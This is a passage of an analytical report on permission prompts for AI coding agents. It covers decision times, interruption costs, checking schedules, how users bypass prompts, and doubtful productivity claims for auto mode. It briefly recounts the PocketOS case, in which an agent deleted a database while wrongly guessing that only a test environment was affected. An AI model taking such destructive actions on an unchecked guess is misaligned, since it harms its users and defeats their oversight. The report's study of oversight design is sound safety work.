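The effect is the hardest part to get right. In the branch example, ordinary software can use Git to find which work hasn't reached the main branch. The software shouldn't rely on the agent, which at PocketOS had only guessed that its deletion would affect the test environment. A system like Caper could show the effects of some other commands by first running them in an isolated copy of the workspace. For many test runs, an accurate prompt would have to state that the command runs code in the project and that its effects are unknown. Hossain and colleagues' design shows such gaps and lets the user open the record behind each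 claim.

The evidence for the "undo" line is the weakest, because none of the prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study had one. The case for it rests on what users want and the harm mistakes can do. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, without having to click to approve. But an editor often has no way to determine which actions are reversible. Railway deletions used to be reversible or not depending on whether they came from the dashboard or the API, so the service would have to supply that information.

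A prompt with all four parts takes longer to read, so it is worth using only for some requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the summary took about ten seconds longer than the exact arguments alone and raised the share of harmful requests caught by 19 percentage points. If each harmful request that gets through loses the user a working day, the summary saves time overall only when more than about one request in 560 is harmful. Counting the extra refusals of harmless requests would raise that threshold. Requests to delete shared branches could plausibly be harmful that often, but repeated requests to run `pytest` would not.

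For the few actions that pass, the editor could also make the user retype the branch names before the delete button works. This would deal with both the person who doesn't read the prompt and the person who reads it but can't tell what the command will do. Neither research group tested the two measures together.

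## What prompts cost in time, and how users avoid them

A prompt that explains an action's consequences takes longer to answer than one that only shows the command. Developers also lose time getting back to the work a prompt interrupted, and an agent does nothing while it waits for an answer. These delays also affect safety, because users who find them too long can turn the prompts off.

### A day of careful reading

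In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with the summary of consequences. The table applies those times to a hypothetical developer who gets 60 prompts a day. The second row shows the result if a sandbox removes 84% of them, the reduction Anthropic reported from its internal use.

| Illustrative day | Plain prompt | Summary of consequences |
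|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
| About 10 prompts, with a sandbox | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

Reading all 60 plain prompts would take a developer about 3% of an eight-hour day, and reading 60 summaries would take about 7%. With the sandbox, the developer could read the more informative summary every time and still spend only a third as long as reading 60 plain prompts.

These times come from volunteers judging unfamiliar office tasks. A developer needs less time to judge a `pytest` command they recognise, and more if they have to open a script to see what it does. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action, but many users of AI editors probably take less because they don't read the prompt. Someone who approves by reflex in two seconds spends only two minutes a day on 60 prompts, but gets very little protection.

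### Getting back to the code

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed almost 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers who used Eclipse and Visual Studio. They measured how long programmers took to make their first edit after a break. Among sessions with any edits, programmers made the first one within a minute in only 10% and took more than half an hour in about 30%. In the Visual Studio recordings, they made their first edit without looking at other parts of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. Parnin and Rugaber think many programmers were looking around to remember what they had been doing.

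A permission prompt is a much smaller interruption than the breaks in the study, which counted a new session only after at least 15 minutes without activity. The recordings don't show why the programmer stopped, and some of the delay before the first edit was probably spent on useful work, such as debugging.

Experiments with other kinds of tasks, which Parnin and Rugaber review, measured recovery times in seconds. People restarted faster when the screen still held cues to what they had been doing. In one experiment, even moving the mouse pointer away from the last button clicked slowed them down. A prompt that leaves the code visible should therefore delay a developer by seconds rather than minutes. But if the developer needed 15 seconds to resume work after each of 60 prompts, that would take another 15 minutes a day, about as long as reading the plain prompts.

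The long delays in the study are more relevant to a developer who starts an agent and then leaves to do something else.

### An agent that waits for an answer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit through. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If an agent asks for permission five minutes into a job and the developer doesn't look at the screen until 40 minutes later, a decision that takes ten seconds delays the work by 40 minutes.

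Prompts cause longer delays when no one is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article written for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes for colleagues to review. An unanswered prompt at 10:05 would have left the agent idle for nearly the whole night. At Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to a folder.

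Longer runs are more likely to hit a prompt. If each action has a chance *r* of needing approval, the chance that a run of *n* actions needs none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. In OpenAI's sample, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions needed approval to leave the sandbox. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,000 runs of 100 actions would finish without a prompt. After the automated reviewer handled those requests, Codex stopped to ask the user only three times in 10,000 actions, so about 97% of such runs would finish without a prompt. Requests tend to cluster, so more runs would avoid prompts than this calculation suggests, but the difference between the two designs would remain large.

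A developer who runs several agents at once can work with one while another waits, but prompts arrive more often, and each may concern a different task that the developer has to recall. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open. Claude Code's desktop app gained a sidebar for managing parallel sessions, according to thezvi in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) writes that some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents. If 100 agents each produced 60 prompts a day, reading them at 16.3 seconds each would take 27 hours, so nobody could approve every action individually. Osmani describes a manager agent that checks the other agents' work and brings the user only the decisions a person has to make.

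### When stopping to check saves time

Checking can also save time if it catches a mistake before the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) modelled this trade-off for agents that carry out long tasks. In the model, a check means reviewing the work so far, not giving permission for the next action.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and gets the second one wrong, which spoils every later step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 10, for a total of 19 steps and 380 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 5 before continuing, for a total of 14 steps and 280 seconds. The extra check saves 100 seconds of the agent's time, but it would have saved none if the agent had made no mistake.

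In the model, *i* is the last step the user has confirmed and *j* is the step after which the user checks next. The expected time for the rest of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *B*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *B*(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time the check takes, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right, and *B*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum covers each step *m* between *i* and *j* where the first mistake could be. *Q*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*, *D*(*m*) is the time the user needs to find it, *F*(*m*) is the time to explain the correction, and *R*(*m*) is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. The last term is the time to finish from the step before the mistake. The software works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the next check that gives the shortest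 expected time.

Frequent checks increase *C*, while infrequent ones increase *D* and *R*, so the best schedule puts checks where the agent is unreliable. In one example with five steps, the agent gets the first two right 70% of the time and the other three 85% to 90%. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

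The comparison was with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show how much time users would save if they no longer approved every action. None of the tasks involved programming. The agents were also designed to make mistakes. They got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gave them about a one in three chance of completing a task without a mistake. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete a ten-step task correctly nine times out of ten, and most checks along the way would find no mistakes.

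The model also counts only time, and its checks happen after the agent has carried out a step. A check immediately after the PocketOS deletion would have found the database already gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs, such as money and risk, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. If the agent can't redo or undo an action, that check has to come before the action, as a permission prompt does.

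### How Claude Code users avoid prompts

Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts to save time. In March 2026, Anthropic described two ways to avoid prompts in Claude Code. It called the sandbox safe but a lot of work to maintain, and the startup option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` unsafe in most situations. In August, Anthropic published figures on how often people avoided prompts for shell commands.

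| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The first figure dates from June 2026, when it was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

An allow rule for `npm test` may just save a developer from answering the same question again, but broad rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of users with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If not, about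 24% of all active users have a broad rule.

The 62% is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" and people who always use bypass mode. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where bypass mode is less dangerous. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off, so better wording or a clearer layout would have made no difference at that point.

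### Why a strict default can protect less

A strict default protects only the people who keep it. Suppose an editor's prompts catch 60% of harmful requests, but 40% of users find them so tiresome that they switch to bypass mode. If all users face the same number of harmful requests, the prompts catch 36% of them overall (0.6 × 0.6). A less demanding check that caught 50% but led only 10% of users to bypass it would catch 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

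The numbers are invented, but they show why a company that judges a default by its effect on careful users can reach a different conclusion from one that considers all users.

Forbidding bypass mode doesn't stop users from wanting to avoid prompts. Nuro thought letting engineers skip permissions was too dangerous, but Vorwerck reports that the engineers hated answering the prompts. One of them began building a replacement that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when Claude Code's auto mode arrived.

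It is less certain whether a milder default draws people away from bypass mode. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he considered auto mode better than bypass mode because it checked his agent's actions against his request, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature. Its figures on bypass mode also predate the switch to auto mode as the default, so they can't show whether the share of unprotected sessions has fallen since.

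### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic also measured how experienced users shift from approving actions to watching the agent. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

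The second increase is much smaller than the first. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes it as slight, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The rise may also have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that heavily may have worked differently from the start.

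Most of the reasons users gave for interrupting Claude had little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or "excessive", which could include some overreach. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they needed. None of the listed categories was specifically about stopping a harmful action, but they cover only about two thirds of the interruptions.

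A user watching the agent work can catch a mistaken edit in time, but not a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study needed a median of 16 seconds to judge even a short description of an action.

Watching an agent also takes effort, and nobody does it when the agent runs overnight. Before their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people who had tried several agents. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time. In three trials with the cooking game, people noticed that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Wu and colleagues found that many developers considered supervision mentally demanding, even though most said that agents had reduced their workload.

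A user could watch most actions and approve only the ones that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. If the same share held for an AI editor, an agent that took 1,000 actions in a day would prompt the user eight times. Reading eight summaries at 33.2 seconds each would take under five minutes. But the 0.8% estimate relies on Claude's classification of actions across many industries. An editor would also have to recognise an irreversible action before running it, which is often difficult.

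Some of the people Vorwerck interviewed already divide their work in a similar way. The Gusto engineer goes back to checking each call by hand when a session can change production systems. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has told the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

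### Do fewer prompts lead to more work?

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't say whether it compared them with their colleagues or with their own work before they switched. It also gives no sample size, period or margin of error.

If the comparison is between different people, those who adopted auto mode may simply have been more productive already. Suppose heavy users of Claude Code ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship six, whatever mode they use. If 75% of auto mode users are heavy users but only 30% of the others are, auto mode users average 9 pull requests and the others 7.2. Auto mode users then ship 25% more, even though auto mode has no effect. Comparing the same people over time would avoid this problem, but they may have switched to auto mode when a busy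 project began or a better model came out.

The time spent reading prompts can't easily explain a gain of that size. In the illustrative day, 60 plain prompts took about 3% of working time. Most of the rest of the gain would have to come from auto mode cutting interruptions and idle waiting, or letting people run more agents at once. That is plausible for someone whose agents work overnight. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But a mode that removes most prompts would lengthen those stretches whether or not the agent produced anything worthwhile.

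More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. A developer can split one change into three small requests, and an agent can produce changes that nobody needed or that colleagues later reverse. Someone also has to review the requests. The Nuro agent finished three overnight, which left its owner to read them in the morning. If reviewers can't keep up, the time developers save on prompts may be lost to a backlog of unread code, or people may approve code without close review.

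Users' impressions don't settle the question either. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer on their tasks. The tools have improved since then, but the developers' mistake is a reason to be careful with customers' praise. A fairer test would assign auto mode to some teams at random, then compare them with the other teams on features released, faults found by users and hours colleagues spent on review.
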